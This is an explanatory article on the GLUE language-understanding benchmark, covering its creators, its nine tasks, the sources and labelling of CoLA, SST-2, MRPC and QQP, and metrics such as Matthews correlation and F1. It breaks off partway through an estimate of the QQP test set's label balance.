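# The GLUE benchmark: its nine tasks, how they were assembled, and why it became a standard test

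## What GLUE is and what it was built to test

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine tests of how well a computer program handles written English. In each test, the program reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and answers one fixed question, such as whether the sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether the second sentence follows from the first. A server marks the answers, and the program's GLUE score is its average over the nine tests.

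Six researchers made GLUE: Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh and Samuel Bowman at New York University, Julian Michael and Omer Levy at the University of Washington, and Felix Hill at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They posted a first version of their paper in April 2018, presented a three-page version that November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Brussels on analysing neural networks for language, and published the full paper in 2019 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. By then GLUE was becoming a standard test. In *GLUE Explained*, a tutorial from November 2019, McCormick and Ryan treat it as essential for anyone who wants to know how researchers judge models like BERT, the Google system that dominated the field at the time. Models passed the human score that same year, and GLUE is now mainly of historical interest.

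### Why one task at a time was not enough

In 2018 most language programs were built for one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A research group would gather labelled examples of the task and design a model for it, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A second task usually required a second model. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *GLUE* that these models also struggled with text unlike their training data.

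A program trained only on film reviews may learn that "predictable" is a bad sign, and will then misjudge a review that praises a car's predictable steering. It has learned one of the "superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs" that the GLUE team wanted models to get beyond, and testing it on more film reviews would not expose the fault.

People who read English well can apply the same ability to a news report, a novel or a question on a website, and the GLUE team wanted programs with some of that generality. A program can do well on a single-task test by specialising in that task. As McCormick and Ryan put it, each language task probes one particular aspect of understanding, so a test meant to favour general ability had to combine many tasks and many kinds of text, and include every task in the score.

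### How researchers train and test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), one of the nine datasets in GLUE, is typical. It consists of pairs of sentences from online news, each with a human judgment on whether the two mean the same thing, and it is divided into three parts.

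The model learns from the training set of 3,668 pairs. An algorithm compares the model's answers with the human ones and adjusts the parameters to bring them closer. Researchers use the development set of 408 pairs to make choices during development, such as which of ten trained variants to keep. The test set of 1,725 pairs is used only for the final score. It has to be separate because a model can memorise its training pairs, and because the variant that scores best on the development set does so partly by luck.

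Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little without a baseline for comparison, usually the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. In WNLI, the smallest of the nine datasets, 95 of the 146 test answers are "not entailment", so always giving that answer scores 65.1%. A score of 66% there is almost no evidence that a model can do the task.

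Labelled examples cost money, while raw text is almost free, so a model is first pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. It learns to predict, for instance, the missing word in "She put the kettle on to make some ___". Nobody has to label anything, since the text already contains the answer, and a model that fills such gaps well must have learned a good deal of grammar and some everyday knowledge. The model is then fine-tuned, which means it trains further on one task's labelled examples, such as the 3,668 news pairs. Because it has already learned English, it only has to learn from those pairs what counts as a paraphrase.

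When GLUE appeared, researchers were only starting to adopt this two-step method for whole sentences. ELMo, then a leading approach, pretrained two word-predicting networks and fed their internal states to a separate model.

### The nine tasks

Two of the tasks concern a single sentence and three compare the meaning of two sentences. The other four take the form of natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. For example, "Maria sold her car to a neighbour" entails "Maria sold something". The sizes below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and the names of the answers mostly follow the GLUE page at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data.

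| Task | Question | Possible answers | Source of the text | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | acceptable, unacceptable | linguistics books and journal articles | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is the opinion favourable? | positive, negative | film reviews | 67,349 | 1,821 | accuracy |
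| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do the two sentences mean the same? | equivalent, not equivalent | online news | 3,668 | 1,725 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How close in meaning are the two sentences? | a number from 0 to 5 | headlines, captions and other sources | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Are the two questions the same question? | duplicate, not duplicate | the question-and-answer site Quora | 363,846 | 390,965 | accuracy and F1 |
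| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | entailment, contradiction, neutral | ten kinds of speech and writing | 392,702 | 19,643 | accuracy |
| QNLI (Question NLI) | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | entailment, not entailment | Wikipedia | 104,743 | 5,463 | accuracy |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first sentence entail the second? | entailment, not entailment | news and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 3,000 | accuracy |
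| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | entailment, not entailment | hand-written puzzles, with a test set based on fiction books | 635 | 146 | accuracy |

F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks where one answer is much more common than the other. The Pearson and Spearman correlations measure how closely a program's similarity ratings track the human ones.

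Some of the sizes differ from those in the paper. Wang and colleagues listed about 7,000 training pairs for STS-B, for example, probably because they counted the 1,500 development pairs too. The sizes also vary widely. Quora's questions make up about 92% of all the test examples in GLUE but count for one ninth of the score, the same as the 146 puzzles in WNLI.

### The rules behind the selection

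The team created none of the nine datasets for the benchmark. They reused established ones and changed the format where necessary, so they did not have to collect about 950,000 labelled training examples. CoLA was less established than the others, since the paper that introduced it came out in May 2018, a month after GLUE. Singh and Bowman co-wrote both papers. Reusing datasets also meant that GLUE inherited any flaws in them.

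Every GLUE task takes one or two sentences as input (in practice sometimes a short passage) and requires a label or, for STS-B, a number as output. This format excludes translation, summarising and conversation, where a program has to write text that someone must then judge, but it allows almost any kind of model to take part. GLUE sets no conditions on a model's internal design, and entrants may also use outside training data. For MNLI, the team recommended another 550,000 examples from SNLI, an older NLI dataset.

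GLUE deliberately includes tasks with very little training data. MNLI has more than 600 times as many training examples as WNLI, and RTE and MRPC are also small. In the abstract of their ICLR paper, Wang and colleagues explain that the small tasks are meant to favour models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks. A model trained from scratch can learn a fair amount about inference from MNLI's 392,702 pairs but very little from RTE's 2,490. It has a chance on RTE if it carries over what it learned from MNLI. The team allowed entrants to submit nine separate models, one for each task, but expected the small tasks to make that approach uncompetitive in the end.

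The GLUE paper's first experiments gave some support to the idea that training on several tasks together helps. On RTE, a model trained on that task alone scored 50.4%, about chance, while one trained on all nine tasks scored 61.2%. Joint training could also hurt, and on CoLA it cut the score from 35.0 to 18.9.

GLUE did less to test how models handle text unlike their training data. Half of the MNLI test set, 9,847 pairs, comes from kinds of text absent from its training set, and the WNLI test puzzles derive from fiction. Most of the other tasks draw their training and test examples from similar sources, so a model could do well on them without handling unfamiliar kinds of text.

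To enter, researchers run their model on the test sentences and upload its answers to the GLUE website, where a program grades them and a public leaderboard shows the result. The correct answers for four tasks, CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, had never been published. The creators of those datasets and two people at Quora shared the answers privately with the GLUE team. In Hugging Face's copy of GLUE, MNLI test pairs have the placeholder −1 instead of an answer.

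The other five tasks have weaker protection. The test sets for SST-2, MRPC and STS-B were already public and in common use, along with their answers, so GLUE relied partly on entrants' honesty for those three tasks.

People can still work out hidden answers from the scores. Someone could submit answers for the 146 WNLI puzzles, then flip them one at a time and recover the whole answer key by checking whether each flip raised or lowered the score. People also do a milder version of this unintentionally when they submit many variants of a model and report the one that happened to score best. The website therefore accepted only two submissions a day from each user. At that rate, recovering the WNLI answers takes 73 days, and casual tuning on the test set is too slow to be much use.

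### SentEval and decaNLP

GLUE was not the first attempt to test language models on many tasks at once. A month earlier, Conneau and Kiela (2018), two researchers at Facebook, released *SentEval*, a toolkit that covered well over a dozen datasets, including SST-2, MRPC and STS-B. They complained that results were hard to compare because every group prepared the data in its own way and chose its own settings. Many of the datasets were small, so minor differences in set-up could change the results a great deal. SentEval gave everyone the same scripts and default settings.

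It tested one specific thing, though: sentence vectors. The user's program turns each sentence into a fixed list of numbers, and SentEval trains a small, simple classifier on those numbers. The program that made them does not change. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier receives four lists side by side:

⟨ *u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* \* *v* ⟩

The third is the absolute difference between *u* and *v* at each position, and the fourth is their product at each position. If *u* is (0.9, −0.2) and *v* is (0.8, 0.5), the differences are (0.1, 0.7) and the products are (0.72, −0.10). A small difference means the sentences agree on whatever that position encodes. Real vectors are far longer. InferSent, one of the stronger methods at the time, used 4,096 numbers per sentence.

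The program has to compress each sentence without using the other, which is a weakness. The hypothesis determines which details of the premise matter, so a fixed vector has to keep every detail that might. A model that lines up the words of the two sentences and compares them directly avoids this problem, but it does not fit SentEval's procedure because it produces no separate vector for each sentence.

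Conneau and Kiela reported that on most of their tasks, a system built for that task alone still beat the general-purpose sentence vectors. On SST-2, the specialized system scored 89.5% and the vectors 84.6%. GLUE dropped the restriction to sentence vectors, so models could also read both sentences together or adjust all their parameters to each task.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the software company Salesforce, introduced the other close relative of GLUE, a set of ten tasks called decaNLP. DecaNLP is usually grouped with GLUE's predecessors, but it came out in June 2018, two months after GLUE's first version. The paper turned every task into question answering, so each example has a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question is "What is the translation from English to German?"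 For NLI, the context is the premise, and the question contains the hypothesis and the three possible labels. Because the question identifies the task, a single model can handle all ten without task-specific components. The score is the sum of the ten results, each between 0 and 100, for a maximum of 1,000.

This was a more ambitious idea of generality than GLUE's, since it included translation, summarising and writing database queries. It was also harder to do well on. McCann and colleagues' best joint model scored 571.7 on the development data. The scores of ten copies of the same network, each trained on a single task, add up to 586.1, although they gave no total for these because ten separate models need an additional way to choose between them.

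The joint model gained a lot on extracting facts about relations absent from its training data (34.7 against 15.6) but lost a lot on translation (13.7 against 25.5). decaNLP was a contest for single models, so its entrants had to accept that trade-off. GLUE's entrants could decide how much their models shared, and the same leaderboard accepted everything from nine separate models to one model for all nine tasks.

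## Judging one sentence: grammar (CoLA) and sentiment (SST-2)

CoLA and SST-2 are GLUE's two single-sentence tasks. Researchers built the datasets behind them to study how language works, and the GLUE team simplified both.

### Where the CoLA sentences come from

To show that English has a certain rule, linguists make up a sentence that breaks it, mark it with an asterisk, and print it beside a similar sentence that sounds fine. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of 10,657 example sentences of this kind from 23 publications, including several syntax textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and a 1967 dissertation on how English forms questions. Each sentence is labeled acceptable or unacceptable based on the linguists' own marks, and about 70% are acceptable.

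The training set contains these two:

- Acceptable: "The gardener planted roses in the garden."
- Unacceptable: "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?"

The question about Seamus would be grammatical without the word "that". Sentences like this are good tests because they have only one error, and they are hard to find elsewhere because native speakers rarely write them. Earlier researchers had made bad sentences by deleting words from real ones or by machine-translating them into another language and back. A program trained on those may learn to recognise the damage without learning much grammar.

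Linguists mark sentences with an asterisk for several reasons, so the team left out those whose fault wasn't grammatical. For example, "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" is grammatical but describes an odd event. Linguists star "He loves John" only when "he" means John, and the sentence alone doesn't show which reading to judge. The team also excluded sentences that break only schoolbook rules, such as the one against ending with a preposition, and sentences with made-up words like "arrivable".

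The remaining sentences needed some editing. An entry like "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast" packs two sentences into one, so the team wrote out both. They also completed fragments and replaced rare words by hand to keep the vocabulary within the 100,000 most frequent words of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. For example, "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily".

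Linguists also put question marks on doubtful sentences. The team dropped those marked "?" and counted those marked "??" as unacceptable. Fewer than 3% of the examples had such in-between marks. Some researchers hold that acceptability is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label cannot express. Warstadt and colleagues reply that linguists generally pick examples that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable.

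### The Matthews correlation

A program that always answers "acceptable" gets about 70% of CoLA right without reading anything. For this reason Warstadt and colleagues score CoLA with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and GLUE does the same. The calculation starts from four counts:

- TP (true positives): acceptable sentences that the program accepts
- FN (false negatives): acceptable sentences that it rejects
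- FP (false positives): unacceptable sentences that it accepts
- TN (true negatives): unacceptable sentences that it rejects

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The top of the fraction is the product of the two counts of right answers minus the product of the two counts of errors, and the bottom scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A perfect program gets 1, one that is always wrong gets −1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the labels gets about 0.

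Suppose three programs judge the same 100 sentences, of which 70 are acceptable and 30 are not:

| Program | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| rejects ten sentences at random | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 66% | 0 |
| has some skill | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 75% | 0.38 |

For the program that accepts everything, the top of the fraction is 70 × 0 − 30 × 0 = 0. The bottom is also 0, because the program never rejects a sentence, so the MCC is undefined and by convention counts as 0. This is a sensible choice because the program that rejects at random also gets 0. The top of its fraction is 63 × 3 − 27 × 7 = 189 − 189 = 0, and the bottom is not 0. The skilled program gets 750 / 1,984, or 0.38, although its accuracy is only five points better than accepting everything.

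GLUE multiplies the coefficient by 100. In the GLUE team's first experiments, a simple model that averages the vectors of a sentence's words scored 0.0 on CoLA and 80.0 on SST-2. Averaging discards word order, which often determines whether a sentence is grammatical but matters much less for recognizing a negative review. CoLA scores are also far below the accuracies on other tasks, and GLUE averages the two kinds of scores together.

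### One score for familiar and unfamiliar sources

Seventeen of the 23 publications supplied the 8,551 training sentences, along with 527 for development and 530 for testing. The other six supplied only development and test sentences, 516 and 533 respectively. Warstadt and colleagues call these two groups in-domain and out-of-domain. They scored models separately on each to find out whether a model had learned English grammar in general or only the kinds of examples found in those 17 publications.

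Their best model had an MCC of 0.341 on the in-domain test and 0.281 on the out-of-domain test. The team then tried five other ways of choosing which publications to hold out, and in four of them the models did worse on the unfamiliar sources. The size of the drop depended heavily on which publications they held out.

GLUE merges the two groups into one test set of 1,063 sentences and reports a single score. About half of the sentences come from publications that the model never trained on, so CoLA does test generalisation to some extent, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether a model does worse on that half.

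GLUE also removed a limit on pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with human learners, so they pretrained their main models on only 100 to 200 million words. Children in affluent families hear about 45 million words by the age of four. Removing the limit matters a great deal for CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models got much of the benefit of CoLA training from just 300 sentences, and concluded that this training mostly teaches a model to use grammatical knowledge it already has from pretraining. The GLUE team's first results fit that conclusion. A network trained on CoLA alone scored 15.7, and the same network with ELMo's pretrained word representations scored 35.0.

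### How often expert speakers agree with the CoLA labels

To estimate how well a person would do, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 sentences from the development sets. The students' majority verdict matched the label on 87% of the sentences, for an MCC of 0.713. On average, a single student matched 86.1% of the labels, for an MCC of 0.697. GLUE's human baseline came from crowdworkers instead.

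So about one label in eight conflicts with the judgment of trained native speakers. The sample is small enough that chance could move this rate by about five points either way. The paper also gives agreement rates of 87% and 91% for the in-domain and out-of-domain halves, which would make 89% overall.

Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two points of the disagreement to the scanning software, which garbled a sentence or lost its asterisk in an estimated 1–2% of cases. They attribute the other eleven points to missing context and to dialect differences between the students and the linguists who wrote the examples. For instance, CoLA counts "The men would have been all working" as acceptable, but many speakers would probably reject it.

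The students agreed with one another more than with the labels. On average, each student matched the group's majority 93% of the time, partly because each student's own vote counted towards it. If the students had disagreed with the labels mostly through carelessness, they would have disagreed with each other about as often.

A score of 0.713 is therefore a rough ceiling for a program that judges sentences as these students do. To score well above it, a program has to predict the published marks even where the students would disagree with them. It might do so because it has learned what kinds of sentences linguists tend to mark as unacceptable, or because its pretraining data included the examples, which all come from published works.

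A more recent check found a higher rate of disagreement. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a paper about tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features, describes a feature that responded to ungrammatical text. When it responded to a sentence that CoLA labels acceptable, the sentence often did look wrong. In a follow-up test, three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judged 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them.

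The researchers assumed the models were right and counted all of these sentences as mislabelled, which is probably too many. Their rate is nearly twice the students' rate, and a sample of 200 sentences is unlikely to be so far off by chance. The models must have misclassified some sentences, and linguistics students may also accept unusual constructions that a language model classifies as unacceptable.

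The direction of the errors is more convincing. The researchers found suspicious sentences with the feature, then found the same kind with a much simpler classifier. Most of these sentences were ungrammatical but labeled "acceptable". Lost asterisks would have this effect, because an ungrammatical sentence without its asterisk looks acceptable.

### How film reviews became SST-2

SST-2 is a simplified version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They wanted to study how the sentiment of a sentence arises from the sentiment of its parts. One of their examples is a reviewer's complaint that a film does not care about "any other kind of intelligent humor". The sentence is negative even though the words "intelligent humor" are positive, so a program that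 only counts pleasant words will misclassify it.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, began with 10,662 snippets of Rotten Tomatoes reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected in 2005. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, split about 1,100 snippets into more than one sentence, which brought the total to 11,855. It also divided each sentence into smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words, which gave 215,154 different phrases.

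Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each phrase. They used a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive, that started at neutral. The workers saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of a review would not influence them. Most workers set the slider to one of five positions, so the team merged the scale into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive.

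The two-way version joins the two negative classes, joins the two positive ones and drops the neutral sentences. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) give numerical cut-offs in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, the description of a competition that used the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, they counted sentences below 0.4 as negative and above 0.6 as positive, and removed those in between. Dropping the neutral sentences shrinks the treebank by about a fifth:

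| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences in the treebank | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| Neutral sentences | 1,624 | 229 | 389 |
| Positive and negative sentences | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SST-2 as GLUE distributes it | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |

SST-2's development set has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences (444 and 428), so accuracy is a suitable measure, and always answering "positive" scores about 51%.

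The two-way version is also a weaker test of what Socher and colleagues were studying. They compared their best model, which combines phrases step by step up the parse tree, with one that averages word vectors and ignores word order. With five classes, the two models scored 45.7% and 32.7% on whole sentences. With two classes they scored 85.4% and 80.1%, so a program can do fairly well on the two-way task by noticing which words appear. That approach works less well for negation. On 21 positive sentences and their negated versions, the tree-based model recognised the change of sentiment 71.4% of the time, compared with 19.0% for a model that counted words and word pairs.

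### Why SST-2 has 67,349 training examples

Wang and colleagues write in the GLUE paper that they "use only sentence-level labels" for SST-2. This cannot be true of the training set, because the counts in the table above give GLUE's version almost ten times as many training examples as the treebank has positive and negative training sentences.

The extra examples are phrases. The first hundred rows of the released training data, as displayed on Hugging Face, include "of saucy" (positive), "heroes" (positive) and "sit through ," (negative), and only 13 of them end with a full stop or an exclamation mark. At most 6,920 of the 67,349 examples can be whole training sentences, so about nine in ten are fragments, although the Hugging Face page describes each example as a complete sentence.

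The sizes of the development and test sets exactly match the treebank's counts of whole sentences, so the GLUE paper's statement is right about the examples used for scoring but wrong about the training data.

This arrangement was already common. *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) describes earlier work as conventionally training on all phrases and testing only on sentences. Christopher Potts, who helped create the treebank, also allows phrases in training but only full sentences in development and testing in his lecture slides *Supervised sentiment analysis*.

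Researchers have not agreed on how many phrases to include. Potts counts 260,184 positive and negative phrases in the training set, including repeats. The *Cell-aware* paper used 98,794 training examples, and OpenAI used 76,961 in its work on the treebank. The groups probably treated repeated phrases differently. Hugging Face hosts OpenAI's version with a warning not to compare results on it with GLUE's SST-2 scores.

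Training on the phrases does help. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019), a BERT model trained on 155,019 phrases reached 55.1% on the five-class task, against 53.0% for one trained on the 8,544 sentences alone. On a separate set of difficult sentences, the phrase-trained model was much better with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken a sentiment, but worse with irony. Someone who followed the GLUE paper exactly and used only whole sentences would probably have been at a small disadvantage.

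### Ambiguous reviews

SST-2 has few labels that are simply wrong and many sentences with no clear answer. The evidence comes from *DynaSent* (2020), a later sentiment dataset. Its creators sent the treebank's 1,101 development sentences back to crowdworkers, five for each sentence. The workers could answer "mixed" as well as positive, negative or neutral, and a label needed three votes out of five:

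| Original label | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | Now without a majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 | 444 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 | 428 |
| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 | 229 |

Of the 872 sentences in GLUE's development set (the first two rows), 726 (83%) kept their label and only 7 changed to the opposite one. The other 139 (16%) came out as neutral, mixed or without a majority. CoLA's problem is different, because every disagreement there means that the speakers would give the opposite answer.

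In GLUE, a program must choose between positive and negative even when a review praises the acting and condemns the plot. A program that agreed with the new workers on every clear sentence and guessed on the other 139 would score about 91%. A good program could do better than guess, since many mixed reviews lean one way, but the figure shows roughly what score is possible from the clear sentences alone. The best of the GLUE team's first models already scored 90.4% on the test set in 2018, so much of any later improvement must have come from sentences that people do not readily agree on, or from the few wrong labels.

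The labels are even less consistent for the neutral sentences, which SST-2 leaves out. When new raters labeled 229 of them, only 44 came out as neutral again, and 121 received a clear positive or negative label. The *DynaSent* researchers suspect that the original raters also used the middle of the slider for mixed feelings and for uncertainty. They consider their own labels better, though they had a rival dataset to promote. Even so, the two sets of raters clearly meant different things by "neutral". Dropping the neutral class therefore removed many sentences that other readers find clearly positive or negative.

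## Comparing the meaning of two sentences: MRPC, QQP and STS-B

In three GLUE tasks, a program judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, or how close they are in meaning. Differently worded sentences rarely match in every detail, so labellers have to decide which differences matter, and MRPC, QQP and STS-B each use a different standard. Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so building the datasets also meant finding pairs worth labelling. The search methods shaped the datasets as much as the labels did.

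### How Microsoft collected news paraphrases

News sites publish many versions of the same story, which makes them a good place to look for sentences that differ in wording and agree in meaning. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, describe how they built MRPC at Microsoft Research from 32,408 clusters of related articles, gathered from the web over two years. They narrowed the material in four steps:

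1. They paired sentences from the same cluster if the two had similar lengths and differed by at most 20 word edits. They also paired sentences that both came from the first three sentences of their articles, as long as one was more than half the length of the other. This gave 13,127,938 pairs.
2. They kept only articles whose author and copyright holder they could identify. The two sentences also had to share at least three words and differ by at least eight added or deleted words, which removed stories that an editor had republished with a few small changes. This left 49,375 pairs.
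3. A classifier, trained on 10,000 other pairs that two people had labelled by hand, picked out 20,574 likely paraphrases. It relied on clues such as shared words and synonyms from a thesaurus. Dolan and Brockett set it to accept doubtful cases, because they wanted near misses as well as real paraphrases.
4. They drew 5,801 of these pairs at random for people to judge.

Two raters judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They found 3,900 pairs equivalent, or 67%.

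That share results from the filtering. Of the 10,000 pairs used to train the classifier, which had not been through the same filters, only 2,968 (30%) were paraphrases. A program that learns from MRPC to expect two in three candidate pairs to match will label too many pairs "equivalent" on ordinary news.

Because of the filtering, the non-matching third consists largely of pairs that a classifier had mistaken for paraphrases, so a program cannot identify them just by looking for pairs with few words in common. The filtering also means that the equivalent pairs always share at least three words. Dolan and Brockett regret this because they consider paraphrases with little shared wording the most interesting kind. They suggest that the corpus may be unsuitable for training and expect it to be useful mainly for testing, but GLUE uses it for both.

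### What the MRPC raters counted as equivalent

Dolan and Brockett first thought of a paraphrase as entailment in both directions, so that each sentence follows from the other. Almost the only matches under that rule would have been near-copies, so they asked raters to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing "at a high level". In one of their examples, the first sentence reports that American scientists have sequenced the genome of the fungus that causes sudden oak death. The second reports that scientists have worked out the genetic code of a pathogen that has killed tens of thousands of Californian oaks. These are equivalent under the looser rule, although only the second mentions the number of trees.

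The two raters agreed on 84% of pairs, which surprised Dolan and Brockett, who thought the task poorly defined. When they tried to define it better, for example by adding a checkbox for cases where one sentence entailed the other, the raters slowed down and agreed less often. One firm rule that did help was to treat a pronoun or a phrase like "the company" as equivalent to the full name it stands for.

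Before the raters saw the MRPC sentences, Dolan and Brockett replaced certain details, such as days and sums of money, with tags like "%%MONEY%%". The released corpus has the original words. If two reports gave different prices for the same painting, the raters saw the same tag twice, while a program trained on MRPC gets two conflicting numbers and a label that may well be "equivalent".

### Accuracy and F1

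F1, which GLUE uses alongside accuracy for MRPC and QQP, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the program's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" pairs that the program finds. In the notation used for CoLA:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose 20 out of 100 question pairs are duplicates, and two programs look for them:

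| Program | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "not duplicate" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| finds 15 duplicates, with 15 false alarms | 15 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 80% | 0.60 |

The two programs have the same accuracy, although the first never finds a duplicate. The second has a precision of 15/30 and a recall of 15/20, which gives an F1 of 0.60.

F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it matters which answer counts as "yes". F1 works as intended on QQP, where "yes" is the less common answer, but in MRPC "yes" is the more common one. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) gives 66.5% as the majority-class baseline on the MRPC test set. A program that always answers "equivalent" therefore has a recall of 100% and a precision of 66.5%, which gives an F1 of about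 80. The simplest network in Wang and colleagues' first experiments, trained on MRPC alone, had an accuracy of 69.3% and an F1 of 79.4, so its F1 was no better than that program's.

### Quora's duplicate questions

Quora wants a single page for each distinct question, so that readers find all the answers in one place and writers don't have to repeat themselves. In 2017 it released just over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled as duplicates or not. Its announcement, reproduced in Kaggle's *First Quora Dataset Release*, explains that asking for the most populous state in the USA is the same as asking which state has the most people, because the intent is identical.

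Quora's first sample contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicate pairs, bringing their share of the public data to 63%. Some of the added pairs were "related questions", which share a topic but need different answers. Quora warned that the dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site, partly because of this sampling and partly because it had removed some questions, such as those with very long descriptions.

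Duplicates in QQP can often be identified without the text of the questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier using only how often each of the two questions appeared in the dataset and how many other questions had been paired with both. On a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates, it was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a neural network that used the text. Questions that both appear often tend to be duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually aren't. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the added "related questions" appear only a few times each. On MRPC, the same method scored 66.7%, barely above the baseline of 66.5%.

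A program that reads only the text can pick up this pattern too. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the Quora pairs, then gave it 517,970 pairs, each consisting of a question and its copy. All of these pairs are duplicates by definition, but the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had appeared only once.

Repeated questions also make the public data easier. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, counted 537,933 distinct questions, of which 111,780 occur in more than one pair and one occurs 158 times. When they split the data so that no question appeared in both the training and the test part, the accuracy of their neural networks fell by about ten points. Their best model overall added up the vectors of the words in each question. It reached 83.4% accuracy on the ordinary split, better than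 networks that take word order into account, so shared or similar words must be enough to classify a large part of the Quora pairs.

### Why Quora's labels are hard to predict

Quora has published the principle behind its labels but not the instructions it gave to the people who applied it. The principle leaves many pairs open, such as those where one question is slightly narrower than the other:

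| One question | How the other question differs | Quora's label |
|---|---|---|
| How do you prepare for a job interview? | asks about a first interview | duplicate |
| What are the best books for learning piano? | adds "as a beginner" | duplicate |
| What countries provide free education to Indian students? | asks only about European countries and universities | not duplicate |
| What bird is this? | puts the same words in another order ("What is this bird?") | not duplicate |

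The first three pairs have the same structure, but their labels disagree. One could defend the difference by arguing that most advice on interviews or piano books suits beginners, whereas a list of European universities answers only part of the broader question. That argument doesn't justify the label on the fourth pair, which Sharma and colleagues list among those that seem wrong.

Nangia and Bowman (2019) ran into this problem in *Human vs. Muppet*, when they hired crowdworkers to take the GLUE tests. They could not write short instructions that matched the labels, which probably helps explain why people scored below the best models on QQP, and perhaps on MRPC as well.

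Quora warns about the sampling in its announcement. The clearest warning about the labels comes from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, which ran a contest on the same data in 2017. Kaggle calls the labels "inherently subjective" and expects them to be a reasonable consensus overall but often wrong on individual pairs. NodePit, a site where people share data-analysis workflows, has a copy of Kaggle's warning.

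Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, looked for pairs that Quora had wrongly marked as duplicates. They selected 182 "duplicates" in the development set that a BERT model had classified as different and that mentioned different people, places or organisations. Five crowdworkers labelled these again, and by majority vote 150 were not duplicates. In one example, the first question asks how to get a McDonald's franchise and the second how to get one from INOX. The 150 errors, 0.4% of the development set, are a minimum because the researchers checked only these suspicious pairs. They did not look for pairs wrongly marked as different, or for false duplicates that differ in something other than a name.

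### The change of balance in the QQP test set

Wang and colleagues note that the QQP test set has a different balance of labels from the training set, but they give no figure. Published scores allow an estimate. If *E* is the share of wrong answers, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *E*), where TP is now a share of all pairs, and rearranging gives:

TP = F1 × *E* / (2 × (1 − F1))

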